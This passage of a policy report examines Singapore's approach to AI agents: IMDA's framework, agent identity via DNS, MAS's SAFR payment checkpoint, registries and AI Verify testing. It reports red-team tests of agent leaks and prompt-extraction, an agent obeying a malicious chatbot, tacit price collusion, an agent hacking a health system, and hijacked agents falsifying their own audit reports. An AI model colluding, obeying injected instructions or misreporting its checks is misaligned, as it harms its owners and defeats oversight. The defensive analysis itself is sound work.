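IMDA sets out four recommendations on identity:

1. Each agent has its own identity, which it can prove cryptographically.
2. That identity leads back to a supervising agent, a human user or a department that is accountable for it.
3. Records show whether the agent was acting independently or for a particular person.
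4. One central system issues and tracks all the identities, so that the company knows which agents it has and can remove old ones.

The central system belongs to the company. It is not a national register, and the exporter in Vietnam could not look up the café chain's agent in it. IMDA wants an agent to be able to identify itself to other agents, but does not say whose word the other side should accept. (Singapore's technical work on that problem is separate from the framework.)

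An agent's authority should be narrow, expire after a set time or session, and not be transferable. As a rule of thumb, people should not be able to give an agent more permissions than they have themselves.

These rules are easy to apply when an agent has one user. Suppose instead that the café chain's purchasing manager and a branch manager share an agent. The company lets the agent spend up to S$9,000 on an order and read supplier contracts. The purchasing manager may spend up to S$10,000 and read the contracts, while the branch manager may spend up to S$500 and may not read them.

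| Request | Agent's permission | User's permission | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing manager orders coffee for S$8,600 | S$9,000 | S$10,000 | Within authority |
| Branch manager places the same order | S$9,000 | S$500 | Refuse, or refer to the purchasing manager |
| Branch manager asks what the exporter charges under its contract | Yes | No | Refuse |

Each request is subject to the lower of the agent's limit and the user's, which is S$9,000 for the purchasing manager and S$500 for the branch manager. The agent keeps the same identity, but the log must record which manager it was acting for. A company that gives the agent a single login with the purchasing manager's permissions breaks the rule, because the branch manager could then use those permissions through the agent.

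Memory is harder to control. If the agent read the contract for the purchasing manager on Monday and still has the price in memory on Tuesday, it can tell the branch manager the price without reopening the contract, and a check on file access would miss this. The company would need to keep separate memories for the two users, or check each answer as well as each action.

A conversation that includes both managers is harder still, because IMDA's rule of thumb assumes one authorising person. The safest reading would allow only what both managers may do, but then the purchasing manager loses access to the contract whenever the branch manager joins the chat. If the agent starts a second agent to handle the negotiation, and authority cannot be transferred, somebody must issue the second agent its own permissions. IMDA acknowledges that existing identity systems do not handle shared agents or chains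 of agents well.

The consultancy Knovel Engineering tested the internal agent of City Developments Limited (CDL), a Singapore property company, for leaks between users. It used seven accounts and four subject areas, giving 28 combinations. Testers logged in as restricted users and approached forbidden subjects indirectly, for instance by asking about a hotel's revenue from an account limited to property data. They then compared the answers with those given to authorised users. They also gave the agent partly correct versions of its hidden instructions to see whether it would fill in the rest.

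### When the other agent belongs to somebody else

IMDA warns that agents working across companies are harder to test, especially when a company cannot inspect the other system. Agents that behave well alone may still go wrong in combination. IMDA gives the example of pricing agents at rival companies that monitor each other's prices and settle on higher ones without being told to collude.

The framework's remedies mostly suit a company that buys an agent from a supplier. The framework advises the company to settle in the contract who is responsible for security, performance and data protection. The company should also ask for logs and for credentials that identify each agent, and consider another product or a narrower use if the supplier cannot provide them. But the café chain isn't buying the exporter's agent. The two companies may never have dealt with each other, in which case they have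 no contract until their agents make one. The framework leaves that situation largely open, including who bears the loss if the café chain's agent orders ten times too much coffee.

A payroll system from Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company, comes closer to an answer. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues the agent a digital credential that states which employee records it may use and the most it may transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks any that it doesn't allow. The credential is much like the spending-limit field, and it is already in use. But Terminal 3 uses it for its own payroll, and IMDA presents it as one company's practice, not as a format for others to adopt. An exporter could rely on such a credential only if the exporter could read it and trusted the issuer.

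### Advice from the companies that sell agents

Version 1.5 of the framework draws on feedback from more than 60 companies. IMDA also published 14 case studies from companies and agencies, plus one of its own, and invites more. This process makes revision quick. The new version came four months after the first, while an ISO project may take three years.

Companies learn things from running agents that officials would struggle to find out alone. Cyber Sierra, which builds agents that fill in security questionnaires, found that its agent gave wrong answers when old and new versions of a policy sat in the same folder. The team reorganised the documents rather than changing the agent, and recorded each one's version and expiry date so that the agent drew only on current ones. The Star's *Singapore launches framework to safeguard against rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that Teo also hopes to spread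 such knowledge to small and medium-sized companies. Some of these, such as café chains, are unlikely to have an agent safety team.

Large suppliers could shape the guidance that customers and regulators later use to judge them. The acknowledgements include AWS, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Salesforce, which hold five of the eight seats on A2A's steering committee. They also include Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and many small firms, but no trade union or consumer association. For examples of how to test an agent, IMDA refers readers to evaluation tools from Microsoft and AWS, which both sell agent software.

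The case studies vary in how much they reveal. Dayos, an automation company, reports that its ticketing agent replaced an older product in 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in licence fees. It describes careful limits on the agent but gives no error rate, and it sells the platform the agent runs on. The case study of Google's trial with three Singapore agencies includes more about failures. When an agent helped people apply for social assistance, it often included personal details the application did not need. In another test, the agent sometimes opened arbitrary web addresses after a malicious chatbot told it to. This case study may be more open because government testers took part, and it would be good to require their involvement in future ones.

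There is little sign that suppliers have softened the framework's advice about them. IMDA tells customers to question opaque products, and MSD's decision to confine suppliers' agents is unlikely to have pleased the suppliers. Suppliers benefit more from the framework being addressed to companies that deploy agents. It holds those companies accountable for what the agents do and leaves the suppliers' share of responsibility to negotiation. A bank can negotiate those terms with Microsoft, but a café chain will probably have to accept them. This focus on deployers may owe more to habit than to lobbying, since the 2026 framework follows earlier ones written for companies that use AI. IMDA could help outsiders judge suppliers' influence by publishing each company's comments beside the changes IMDA made in response.

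### Whether the rules should bind

The framework is voluntary. In May 2026 the opposition MP Sylvia Lim asked what would turn it into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors, and how the ministry would ensure human accountability without requiring disclosure when an agent was in use. MDDI (2026) answered on 6 May that companies should not allow high-stakes or irreversible actions without human review, and should tell users when they are dealing with an agent. The ministry said it would keep monitoring how sectors used agents and adjust the framework as necessary, but it did not say what would lead it to introduce enforceable standards.

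Alex Yeo and Cai Yinzhou, both MPs from the ruling party, pressed the same point. MDDI (2026) told Yeo on 7 July that the need for regulation depends on how people use a technology, what harm it may cause and whether existing measures work. It added that sector guidelines give regulators useful feedback for later policy, so today's voluntary advice may well become an early version of a binding rule. When Cai asked in August about mandatory requirements for high-consequence uses, MDDI (2026) referred him to the July answer. The factors in that answer are reasonable, but a company could not use them to predict when it would face a binding rule.

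The question became more urgent after an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government health system in June. OpenAI discovered the breach in August but alerted the authorities only weeks later. According to AsiaOne's *Cannot wait for others to tell us* (2026), Teo told Parliament on 6 October that Singapore was still studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses of AI. The next day Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, called the risks of agents "extensions of existing challenges". The government was reviewing how to strengthen its frameworks for more autonomous systems, including the rules on reporting incidents. Asked whether AI developers must notify the authorities promptly, Tan said that Singapore would welcome prompt notification but could not depend on it.

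The government's position had changed only slightly in a year. In October 2025, MDDI had answered a question about agents by pointing to existing laws on data protection, employment and broadcasting (MDDI, 2025). The practical steps since then have mainly concerned testing. AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) reports that IMDA announced a guide to testing agents and an accreditation scheme for testing firms on 14 October. In November another minister, Jasmin Lau, told Parliament that the government was working with industry and foreign partners on safeguards and standards for agents, according to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026).

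Finance is further along. The central bank, MAS, issued guidelines on AI risk on 7 October that cover every financial institution. Benicia Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* that they take effect in October 2027, with some parts following a year later, and that MAS will consult in 2027 on further guidance for agents. The guidelines are not laws either, but MAS supervises the banks and can ask how well they follow them. The guidelines could matter more for the coffee order than IMDA's framework, because the bank has to decide whether to release the S$8,600.

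The best argument for voluntary rules is that they can be updated quickly. For logging in through MCP, IMDA cites the protocol's November 2025 edition, and the maintainers rewrote the core of MCP eight months later. A law requiring the November rules would soon have been out of date. This is a reason to keep technical details out of law, but the case for waiting is weaker for duties to disclose that a customer is talking to an agent or to report a serious incident, because those duties do not depend on which version of MCP a company runs.

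Voluntary status also limits the framework's usefulness for trade. If the café chain tells the exporter that it follows IMDA's advice, the exporter has no easy way to check. When Cai asked in February how the ministry would audit AI models for compliance with the framework, MDDI (2026) replied that testing standards were still developing. A binding rule would not solve this by itself, since a foreign company would still want evidence of enforcement.

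### What other countries have borrowed

Governments often cite one another's documents, but a citation shows only that someone knew the document existed. Borrowing from a document is clearer evidence of influence. IMDA distinguishes between the two in its footnotes. It labels its description of an agent "adapted from" the International AI Safety Report, but writes only "see" before most of the company guides it lists.

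ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, has clearly borrowed from Singapore's AI frameworks. Its digital ministers endorsed the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics at a meeting in Singapore in February 2024. The guide's main advice comes under the same four headings as Singapore's 2020 framework, in the same order, and includes that framework's matrix for matching human supervision to the likelihood and severity of harm. A 2025 companion guide on generative AI follows the nine subject areas of Singapore's 2024 framework.

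Singapore has changed the text of a regional document, which meets part of the test of influence. It is less certain that Singapore has changed anyone's behavior, because the ASEAN guides are also voluntary. Vietnam, where the coffee exporter is based, passed a binding AI law in December 2025, so at least one ASEAN member evidently did not think the shared guidance was enough.

The AI Playbook for Small States is weaker evidence of Singapore's influence. Singapore and Rwanda launched it in September 2024 for the digital arm of the Forum of Small States. It shares members' experience with AI policy, which is useful to a ministry with few AI staff, but publishing it shows only that Singapore offered advice. Showing influence would require a later policy in which a member adopted a passage or procedure from the playbook.

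ASEAN may draw on Singapore's framework for agents, as it did on the earlier ones. Singapore leads ASEAN's working group on AI governance, as MDDI noted at the launch, and takes over the ASEAN chair in 2027. The first regional guide came four years after the Singapore text it drew on, and the second came within a year of its Singapore source. As chair, Singapore can put agents on the agenda, but ASEAN decides by consensus, and members with their own laws may want changes. An ASEAN version of the framework would give companies in the region a common vocabulary for an agent's identity and authority. It would not give their agents a common message format, because Singapore's framework does not specify one.

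Some parts of the agent framework would be better evidence of its influence abroad than others. Computer scientists have recommended since the 1970s that programs get only the permissions they need, so finding that advice in a foreign guide would not show that the framework influenced it. It would be much better evidence if the guide recommended recording the capacity in which an agent acted, along with the framework's other three recommendations on identity, in similar words.

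## Singapore's work on identity and authority for AI agents

On 4 November 2026, Tin Pei Ling, a member of Singapore's Parliament, proposed a national registry of AI agents. Anyone dealing with an agent could use the registry to check the agent's identity and its mandate, meaning what its owner has authorised it to do. According to CNA's *Adjournment motion on national digital identity infrastructure for AI agents* (2026), Tin argued that agents now act on people's behalf, so others must be able to identify them and hold somebody accountable. With such a registry, the coffee exporter in Vietnam could confirm that the purchasing agent came from a café chain in Singapore and had permission to buy.

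Jasmin Lau, replying for the government, said that confidence in an agent depends on its identity, what it is allowed to do and who is accountable for its actions. Lau supported Tin's aims but did not promise a registry. AsiaOne reports that the government will build on emerging standards, then assess whether Singapore needs common infrastructure such as a national registry. The government also wants to avoid "walled gardens", in which agents work only on one company's platform.

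This order of work makes sense because Visa, Google and several internet companies are already developing ways to identify agents, and a registry that Singapore designed now might not fit whatever the rest of the world adopts. The drawback is that the companies' systems gain users while Singapore waits.

Singapore is already building a registry of AI agents for its own civil service. Marketing-Interactive's *Singapore to create registry for AI agents* reports that GovTech is designing it for the government's 150,000 public officers, to track who owns each agent and what the agent does. This is much easier than Tin's proposal, because the government can order its agencies to register their agents but can't order a Vietnamese exporter to do so. In The Business Times' *AI agents must be as accountable as human workers*, a regional vice-president of Ping Identity, which sells identity software,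 praised the registry and compared agent registries to a human-resources system. That comparison fits an employer's registry better than one used for trade between companies, since a seller does not normally check a buyer's personnel files.

### From a name to a verified agent

IMDA is looking to the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory, for an answer to Lau's question about identity. DNS turns memorable names into the numerical addresses that computers use. No single organisation holds the whole directory. Root servers point to the servers for each top-level domain, such as .com or Vietnam's .vn. Those servers point to where the records for each name under that domain are held, and the holder of a name decides what its records contain.

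Two proposals would extend this system to agents. DNS for AI Discovery (DNS-AID), which the network company Infoblox first developed, lets a company publish its agents' addresses under its own domain name. Agent Name Service (ANS), which the domain seller GoDaddy founded, gives each registered agent a unique, readable name and an identity that others can verify cryptographically, according to Zawya. For verification, ANS uses digital certificates like those that protect websites, in which an issuer vouches that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular name.

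Suppose the exporter holds the domain hoacoffee.example, and the café chain knows that name from an earlier invoice. If the exporter uses both systems, a lookup could run like this:

1. The café chain's agent asks a DNS resolver, a server that looks up names, for `sales._a2a._agents.hoacoffee.example`. The name follows a pattern in Williams (2026), *AI Trust & Governance With DNS*, a presentation by an Infoblox employee: the agent, the protocol, the word "agents" and the company's domain. An agent that did not know the first part could ask for the company's index instead.
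2. Unless the resolver has a recent answer in storage, it works its way down from a root server to the exporter's own name server.
3. The name server replies with the address at which the sales agent accepts A2A messages.
4. The resolver checks the digital signatures on the reply. Under DNSSEC, a security extension to DNS, each level of the directory vouches for the key of the level below. A chain of signatures therefore runs from the root to the exporter's record, and a forged address would break it.
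5. The café chain's agent connects, and the sales agent presents its certificate. The café chain's agent checks the name, the issuer and the expiry date. It also checks that the sales agent holds the matching private key, which the sales agent shows by signing some fresh data.
6. The exporter can also publish the expected key or certificate in DNS. If the sales agent presents a different one, the café chain's agent drops the connection.

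The two agents can then exchange the agent card and the quote under A2A as before.

This stops a thief who copies a trusted exporter's card and changes the address, because the thief cannot publish records under the exporter's domain. But the thief can register hoa-coffee.example for a few dollars, publish valid records under it and get a valid certificate for it. If a fake invoice gave the café chain's agent that domain, the agent would complete all six steps and then order from the thief.

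| What the café chain wants to know | What a successful lookup tells it |
|---|---|
| Does the agent belong to whoever controls this domain? | Yes |
| Did anyone alter the address on the way? | No, provided the exporter signs its DNS records |
| Is the domain's holder a real coffee exporter? | Nothing |
| May the agent commit the exporter to a price of S$8,600? | Nothing |
| Will the agent behave well? | Nothing |

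An honest exporter's agent can also go wrong later while keeping its name and certificate. The certificate still helps with accountability, because the café chain can trace the agent to the exporter's domain and complain.

DNS-AID's designers claim little more than this. Williams describes the aim as solving "a small part of the discovery and identity problem space", and Infoblox does not propose using DNS to catalogue all of an organisation's agents. A separate catalogue of suppliers is therefore still needed.

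Singapore could supply some of the missing evidence about companies on its own. IMDA owns the company that runs the .sg domain, and names ending in .com.sg are for registered businesses, so a foreign buyer that sees one has some reason to think it belongs to a real company. The national company register could also list each company's domain beside its registration number. The buyer's agent could then check that the domain in the lookup belonged to the company on the invoice.

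### IMDA and the unfinished drafts

Lau told Parliament that IMDA was working with GoDaddy, Infoblox, Cloudflare and Google to explore whether DNS could identify and verify agents across platforms. AsiaOne's account of the speech mentions no trial, timetable or proposed text, and neither IMDA nor the companies have announced that the work has changed a draft.

Three of the four companies also helped start the DNS-AID project at the Linux Foundation (2026), which announced it on 27 May. The eight initial members included Cloudflare, GoDaddy and Infoblox, but not Google or any government agency. The project has working software that developers can try, and is open to contributions from anyone.

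Both proposals were drafts at the IETF, the internet standards body, in May 2026, as Techzine reported. The companies call them open standards, but an Internet-Draft has no official standing. Anyone can submit one, and it lapses after about six months unless its authors post a new version. Many drafts never become IETF standards, which normally requires adoption by a working group, broad agreement on the text, and approval from the IETF's steering group.

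So far, most of the advice has gone from the companies to Singapore. When the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore consulted on a guide to securing agents, Infoblox recommended DNS-AID and warned that relying on a few central registries would create single points of failure. Infoblox sells DNS services, GoDaddy sells domain names and Cloudflare runs DNS for its customers, so all three stand to gain if every agent needs a DNS record. IMDA would benefit from hearing from banks, exporters and consumer groups too.

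Even so, IMDA has a better chance of influence here than with MCP or A2A. Until a working group adopts a draft, its authors decide what goes into it, and IMDA is already talking to their employers. It could ask, for instance, for an optional field that holds a company's registration number. The IETF publishes each version of its drafts and the discussion on its mailing lists, so outsiders could check whether a new field came from Singapore. Engineers in Singapore were also involved early in an older change to the domain name system that allowed names in non-Latin scripts.

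### One payment through the MAS framework

After a bank verifies an agent's name, it still has to decide whether to release S$8,600. MAS and eight companies addressed that decision in *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), a white paper published on 3 July 2026. "Runtime" means when the agent acts, as opposed to a test before launch or an audit afterwards. PYMNTS's *Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* lists the companies as Ant International, Circle, HSBC, JPMorganChase, Manulife, Mastercard, OCBC and Visa.

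SAFR puts a checkpoint between an agent's decision and the system that would carry it out. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes SAFR's four components: an identity check, a rule repository, an engine that determines what happens to each action, and a log.

Suppose the café chain's bank offers its business customers a payment agent. The café chain has signed a mandate that allows coffee purchases of up to S$9,000. The bank has a rule of its own that a person must approve any payment above S$5,000 to a new foreign payee. The S$8,600 payment then goes through these steps:

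1. The agent fills in a "governance envelope", a structured record of what it intends to do, why, and on what evidence. Here the envelope contains the amount, the exporter's account, the order and the quote. It also lists the tools the agent used and the checks it made.
2. The bank matches the agent to its entry in the bank's registry. If there is no match, nothing else happens.
3. The bank retrieves the rules that apply, which include the café chain's mandate, the bank's own limits and the law on money laundering.
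4. The decision engine compares the payment with the rules. The amount is within the mandate, but the exporter is a new foreign payee, so the engine pauses the payment and sends it to a person.
5. The café chain's purchasing manager reads the envelope, recognises the order and approves it. The bank sends the money.
6. The log records the envelope, the mandate, the rules, the outcome and the reason for it, in a form that shows any later tampering.

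The engine has four possible outcomes, and the same agent could meet all of them in a week.

| Proposed payment | Outcome |
|---|---|
| S$400 to the usual milk supplier | Execute automatically |
| S$700 to the same supplier, which is unusually high | Execute, but flag for monitoring |
| S$8,600 to the new exporter | Pause for a person to decide |
| S$86,000 to the exporter, because the agent ordered 5,000 kilograms by mistake | Deny |

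*SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026) lists the white paper's five factors for setting these thresholds: how easy the action is to reverse, how much money it involves, how badly it could hurt the customer, how sensitive it is for regulators, and how unusual it is. A payment to a new payee abroad, for example, is both hard to reverse and unusual.

In the last row of the table, the bank stops the most expensive mistake in the coffee order before anyone has to argue about liability. The café chain may still owe the exporter something for the order its agent placed, because SAFR covers the payment but not the contract.

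The white paper also addresses how banks hand decisions to people. At present, according to the passage Boksic quotes, the handoff may be no more than "a notification, an email alert, or a dashboard flag". It has no deadline and leaves no audit record. Under SAFR, the reviewer gets the same structured envelope that the decision engine used.

Reviewers' time is limited, though. Suppose a bank's agents propose 10,000 payments a day, of which 10 are wrong. The checkpoint catches nine of those and also stops 2 per cent of the sound payments, which is about 200. At three minutes each, reviewing these roughly 209 payments takes more than ten hours a day. Fewer than one in twenty of them is wrong, so reviewers may get into the habit of approving everything. Stricter thresholds might catch the tenth bad payment, but would also stop more good ones.

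A harder problem is that the agent writes its own envelope. If a hostile message has taken control of the agent, it may report checks it never made, and the white paper acknowledges that a skilled attacker could make the false report consistent. Boksic proposes keeping a separate record of the agent's network traffic and comparing it with what the agent reported. Boksic's employer, Treblle, sells software that keeps such records, but the point is sound, just as a bank would not accept an employee's own description of a transaction as the only evidence for it.

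According to Fintech News Singapore, banks can build the framework by writing agents that produce an envelope before every action, or by placing a gateway in front of existing agents to intercept their requests. The gateway is more practical for software bought from another company, but a gateway that receives only a payment request may have little information about the reason for it.

Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and that it does not anticipate future guidance. MAS does not run a SAFR service, so each bank has to build its own.

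Charltons Quantum's *Singapore* nevertheless advises companies to assume that inspectors will ask about SAFR. It cites MAS's earlier work on AI, including the 2018 fairness and ethics principles, which began as voluntary texts written with industry and now influence supervision. This is a consultant's forecast, and the white paper's disclaimer is evidence against it. But MAS confirmed in August that its guidelines on AI risk would cover agents, and it finalised them in October. A bank that has to show how it controls its agents will find it convenient to cite SAFR.

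### The payment companies' own protocols

SAFR operates inside one institution, but the exporter and its bank also need evidence that the café chain consented. Payment and technology companies are writing protocols to carry that evidence between organisations.

They rely on the same idea of a mandate, which specifies the approved sellers, the spending limit and any other conditions, according to a guide from ACI Worldwide, a payments software company. The agent can then receive a token that replaces the card or account details and works only within those conditions, so a thief who stole the café chain's token could not use it to buy jewellery.

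| Protocol or service | What it adds to an agent's purchase |
|---|---|
| Agent Payments Protocol (Google) | Signed mandates covering the buyer's instructions, the exact order and the payment |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol (OpenAI and Stripe) | A payment token that the agent can pass to the seller |
| Trusted Agent Protocol (Visa) | A signature on the agent's web requests, so that a shop can tell the agent from an unknown bot |
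| Agent Pay (Mastercard) | Payment tokens for agents |

*Introduction and Taxonomy*, an online survey of agent payments, lists Google's three mandates as intent, cart and payment. In the coffee order, the intent mandate would contain the purchasing manager's instruction to buy 500 kilograms for at most S$9,000 within three weeks. The cart mandate would fix the order at S$8,600, and the payment mandate would show the payment network that an agent was involved. If the café chain later denied asking for the coffee, the exporter could produce the signed instruction.

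Google's protocol and SAFR fit together fairly well. SAFR's repository of rules can include mandates from customers, so a bank could store the café chain's signed mandate there and check the payment against it.

The spending-limit field that Singapore might have proposed therefore already exists, but Singapore did not originate it. Google announced its protocol in September 2025, ten months before the MAS white paper, and the white paper describes Google's mandates. Mastercard also introduced Agent Pay in 2025, and Visa announced its protocol that October, according to *Future Directions*, another chapter of the online survey. Visa and Mastercard then helped write SAFR. The resemblance most likely arose because the companies brought the idea to MAS.

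The protocols are still changing. In June 2026 Mastercard added a service for large numbers of very small payments between machines. The Defiant reports that the service attaches spending limits and authorisation rules to each agent, and gives the example of a logistics agent that pays freight and warehouse fees automatically. According to Fortune (2026), Mastercard chose to record the permissions on several public blockchains at first, and its partners include Adyen, Coinbase and Cloudflare. The design might suit a Singapore shipping company very well, but Fortune did not name Singapore's regulator among the partners.

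### Whether MAS can shape the protocols through its banks

Unlike IMDA, MAS has what Long calls particular-intrinsic power, the kind Panama has through its canal. A bank needs MAS's permission to operate in Singapore, and most payments for the café chain's orders have to pass through such a bank. If MAS required banks to see a signed mandate before an agent paid anyone, every payment company that wanted Singapore's business would have to supply one.

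Whether the requirement spread abroad would depend largely on its cost. HSBC and JPMorganChase work in dozens of countries and would like to run one system everywhere. If Singapore asked for one extra field, they might well include it worldwide, because maintaining a separate Singapore version would cost more. If it asked for something expensive, such as local storage of every envelope, they would probably build it for Singapore alone. Drezner's argument about large markets would then hold, and a small regulator would have the best chance of spreading its requirements if they were inexpensive and useful to banks elsewhere.

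MAS has little competition from other regulators so far. PYMNTS judged in August that Singapore had gone further towards a concrete technical answer than most. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority was talking about "stewardship" in place of detailed rules for every case, Hong Kong relied on voluntary frameworks, and EU supervisors had called only for "enhanced governance" of advanced AI models in finance. A London bank designing its own checkpoint has few official texts to copy besides Singapore's.

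MAS faces competition from the Agentic Payments Alliance, which Visa, Mastercard, Circle and others formed to standardise their different protocols and systems (American Banker, *Rain, Visa, Mastercard form agentic AI standards group*). The alliance started with about two dozen members. If they agree on a format for mandates, MAS will find it hard to persuade them to change it for one country's banks. Three of SAFR's co-authors belong to the alliance, so MAS could ask them to take its requirements there before the format is final.

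In November MAS became more ambitious. Gan Kim Yong, its chairman and the deputy prime minister, announced safe agent transactions as one of three national AI missions for finance in a *Ministerial Keynote* on 18 November (Gan, 2026). The next day the managing director, Chia Der Jiun, announced that MAS would develop a Know Your Agent protocol. The name plays on "know your customer", the checks a bank makes before it opens an account. Tan (2026) reports in *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds* that the protocol will help financial institutions determine an agent's identity, authority and mandate.

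Chia also said that many institutions had not yet set terms or channels for agents to use their services. A customer who wants an agent to pay a bill may therefore give it their password. AsiaOne's *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details* (2026) reports that Chia advised against this because there are too few safeguards to keep agents within their instructions. A password also lets the agent do everything the customer can, and the bank may be unable to tell the two apart. A separate channel would let the bank apply a lower limit to agents than to customers, in line with IMDA's rule that an agent's authority should be narrow.

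Know Your Agent could give MAS influence over technical standards because it is meant to work between institutions, not just within one. If Google or Visa later adopted a field that first appeared in the MAS protocol, that would be fairly strong evidence of such influence. A MAS protocol that merely accepted Google's mandates would be useful to Singapore's banks, but Singapore would be using the standard without shaping it.

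Evidence from pilots would help MAS persuade others, but little has been published. Companies have applied SAFR to payments, reviewing documents in wealth management, and preparing material for clients. Fintech News Singapore lists case studies from Mastercard, Ant International, Visa, Circle, Manulife, and OCBC with Bank of Singapore. Neither it nor Rajah & Tann Asia reports how many payments the agents proposed, how many the checks stopped, or how often the checks were wrong. *Mastercard and Visa Race to Control AI Agent Payment Rails* (2026) reports that DBS, another Singapore bank, was the first in Asia-Pacific to test Visa's tools for agent payments, but gives no results.

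MAS's announcement of the white paper, reproduced in Caproasia's *Singapore MAS, Financial Institutions & Fintechs Released White Paper on Safeguards* (2026), promised further pilots and sandbox tests through a new Future of Finance Institute. Terminal 3, whose payroll agent carries a digital credential, is also working with another technology company, Affinidi, on a network for agents that handle overseas transfers and disputed card charges. CNA's *2 tech firms team up to build network* (2026) reports that the network should let agents do this without exposing customers' account details. If MAS published error rates from such trials, foreign regulators would have a much better reason to copy its design.

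Lau's question about accountability is more legal than technical. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) found no legally recognised framework for delegating payment authority to an AI agent, except where the agent's acts count as those of a legal person. It also remains unclear how responsibility is divided between, for example, the digital wallet provider and the company that handles the mandate. A signed mandate is good evidence of what the café chain wanted, but it does not determine who pays if the agent misreads the instruction. Singapore could legislate on this for its own courts without waiting for any protocol.

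### A national registry or names under their owners' control

A national registry could hold information that DNS does not, such as the official name of the responsible company, the person in charge of the agent and the agent's mandate. It could also suspend a dangerous agent's entry. But it would work best for dealings inside Singapore, so it would be less useful to the café chain, which buys its coffee abroad.

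Cross-border trade would require each country to recognise the others' registries. If all eleven ASEAN members built registries and relied on bilateral agreements, they would need 55 of them. A single regional agreement would avoid this, but members would have to negotiate it by consensus. DNS already works in all eleven countries, and people in Vietnam can look up a Singapore domain without having to recognise a Singapore authority.

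China has chosen a more centralised approach. *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) describes a national framework with a unified identity system for agents. A Singapore company that trades with China might have to obtain a Chinese identity for its agent as well as a domain-based one. Lau mentioned that the United States and Estonia are also exploring trusted identities for agents, so more systems may follow. A gateway that matches an agent's identities across systems would be a natural project for a state that trades with all these countries.

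Privacy is a problem for a registry that includes mandates. If the exporter could look up the café chain's limit of S$9,000, it would have little reason to settle for S$8,600. The limit would still be exposed if the registry answered only yes or no when asked whether the agent may spend a given amount. An exporter who guessed that the limit lay between S$8,000 and S$10,000 could halve the range with each question and find the exact dollar in about eleven questions. The registry would have to refuse such queries until both sides had agreed on a price. Its operator would also learn which companies were checking each other's agents, which is valuable commercial information.

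DNS-AID has a smaller privacy problem because a company publishes only the agents it wants strangers to find and does not publish their mandates. But competitors can read those records, and resolvers can see some of the lookups.

Infoblox's warning about single points of failure is reasonable, even though the company has a commercial interest in making it. If a national registry went offline for an afternoon, every agent that had to consult it would stop trading. The registry would also attract attackers, because anyone who could alter its entries could make a fraudulent agent look official.

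DNS spreads this risk without removing it. Resolvers store recent answers, and several organisations run copies of the root directory, so few users would notice if one root operator failed. A fault at a large DNS hosting company can still take many businesses offline at once. Control is also less widely spread than the word "decentralised" suggests. Of the 12 root server operators Williams lists, nine are American and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. ANS also needs somebody to register agents, and GoDaddy already runs a registry for it. If most companies used GoDaddy's registry, they would depend on one American firm instead of on one government.

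An agent can also carry its own mandate, so that nobody has to store mandates centrally. GLEIF (2026), the foundation behind a global system of identification codes for companies and other legal entities, has proposed "Agent Mandate Credentials" that would work this way. The café chain's agent would carry signed proof of which organisation it belongs to and what that organisation has authorised it to do. It could show this proof to the exporter, who could check it against the organisation's identification code. Because the code works in many countries, it suits a small trading state better than a purely national number. The drawback is that most small companies, including most café chains, do not have such a code, although large financial firms commonly do.

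Singapore could combine these approaches and keep its own registry small. The company register would confirm which domain belongs to which business, DNS would lead to the agent, and the agent would carry its mandate. Singapore would then need a full national registry only for tasks these methods cannot do, such as telling every bank in the country within minutes to stop dealing with a particular agent.

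## AI Verify and the testing of agents

With a verified name and a signed mandate, the coffee exporter would know who sent the purchasing agent and how much it may spend. But only testing can show whether a hostile message would get the agent to hand over its owner's bank details. Singapore has built tools for testing AI since 2022, and it has now taken some of that work to SC 42, the joint ISO/IEC committee on AI.

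### From self-assessment to outside testers

IMDA launched AI Verify as an international pilot in May 2022. The AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library* describes it as a governance testing framework with a software toolkit. The toolkit runs technical tests on a model. For a loan-approval model, it can check whether the error rate differs between men and women, whether a trivial change to an application flips the decision, and which facts about the applicant most affect the decision. The framework also includes process checks, in which the company gathers documents that show, for example, who is responsible for the model.

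According to a guide by Tech Jacks Solutions, AI Verify gives the company a report without a pass or fail, and it runs entirely on the company's own systems, so no data leaves them. This makes it easy to try, but it also makes the report weak evidence for anyone else, because a buyer has to trust that the seller ran the tests properly and reported all of them.

In June 2023 IMDA released AI Verify as open source and set up the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary, to develop it with companies. Its first tests suited models that classify or score things. A chatbot's answers are harder to mark, so Singapore later added Project Moonshot, a toolkit that sends a language model large sets of prompts and scores the replies.

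It is hard to tell how many companies use any of this. More than 50 companies showed interest in the 2022 pilot, and the Foundation opened with more than 60 members, but a company can show interest or join without testing anything. Tests run inside a company also leave no public record. There is a firmer figure for a 2025 pilot, in which outside specialists tested real applications. PR Newswire reports that 16 testers worked with 17 organisations that were using generative AI in ten industries. Seventeen organisations are enough to learn from, but they are weak evidence of demand among companies that did not volunteer. For trade, a better measure would be how many foreign buyers ask for an AI Verify report before they sign a contract.

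The pilot became the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which also pairs companies with testers. The AI Verify Foundation (2025) admits projects that add to what it and IMDA already know, and it suggested agents as one possibility. Testers must also be able to distinguish a test of an application from a test of its underlying model. For instance, a model may reliably refuse to reveal passwords, but the café chain's agent built on it may still email the supplier list to the wrong person.

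The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real-World Generative AI systems* (2025) lists requests from participants in the pilot, including industry standards on what to test and how, an accreditation framework for testing, and more automation. Singapore has since worked on standards and accreditation, both at home and in ISO.

### What the crosswalks match

A crosswalk is a document that matches the requirements of one framework, item by item, to those of another. AI Verify has one with the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the American standards agency NIST, and one with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. Testing before release is a subject that all three cover, and a match on it could look like this:

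| Document | What the company does |
|---|---|
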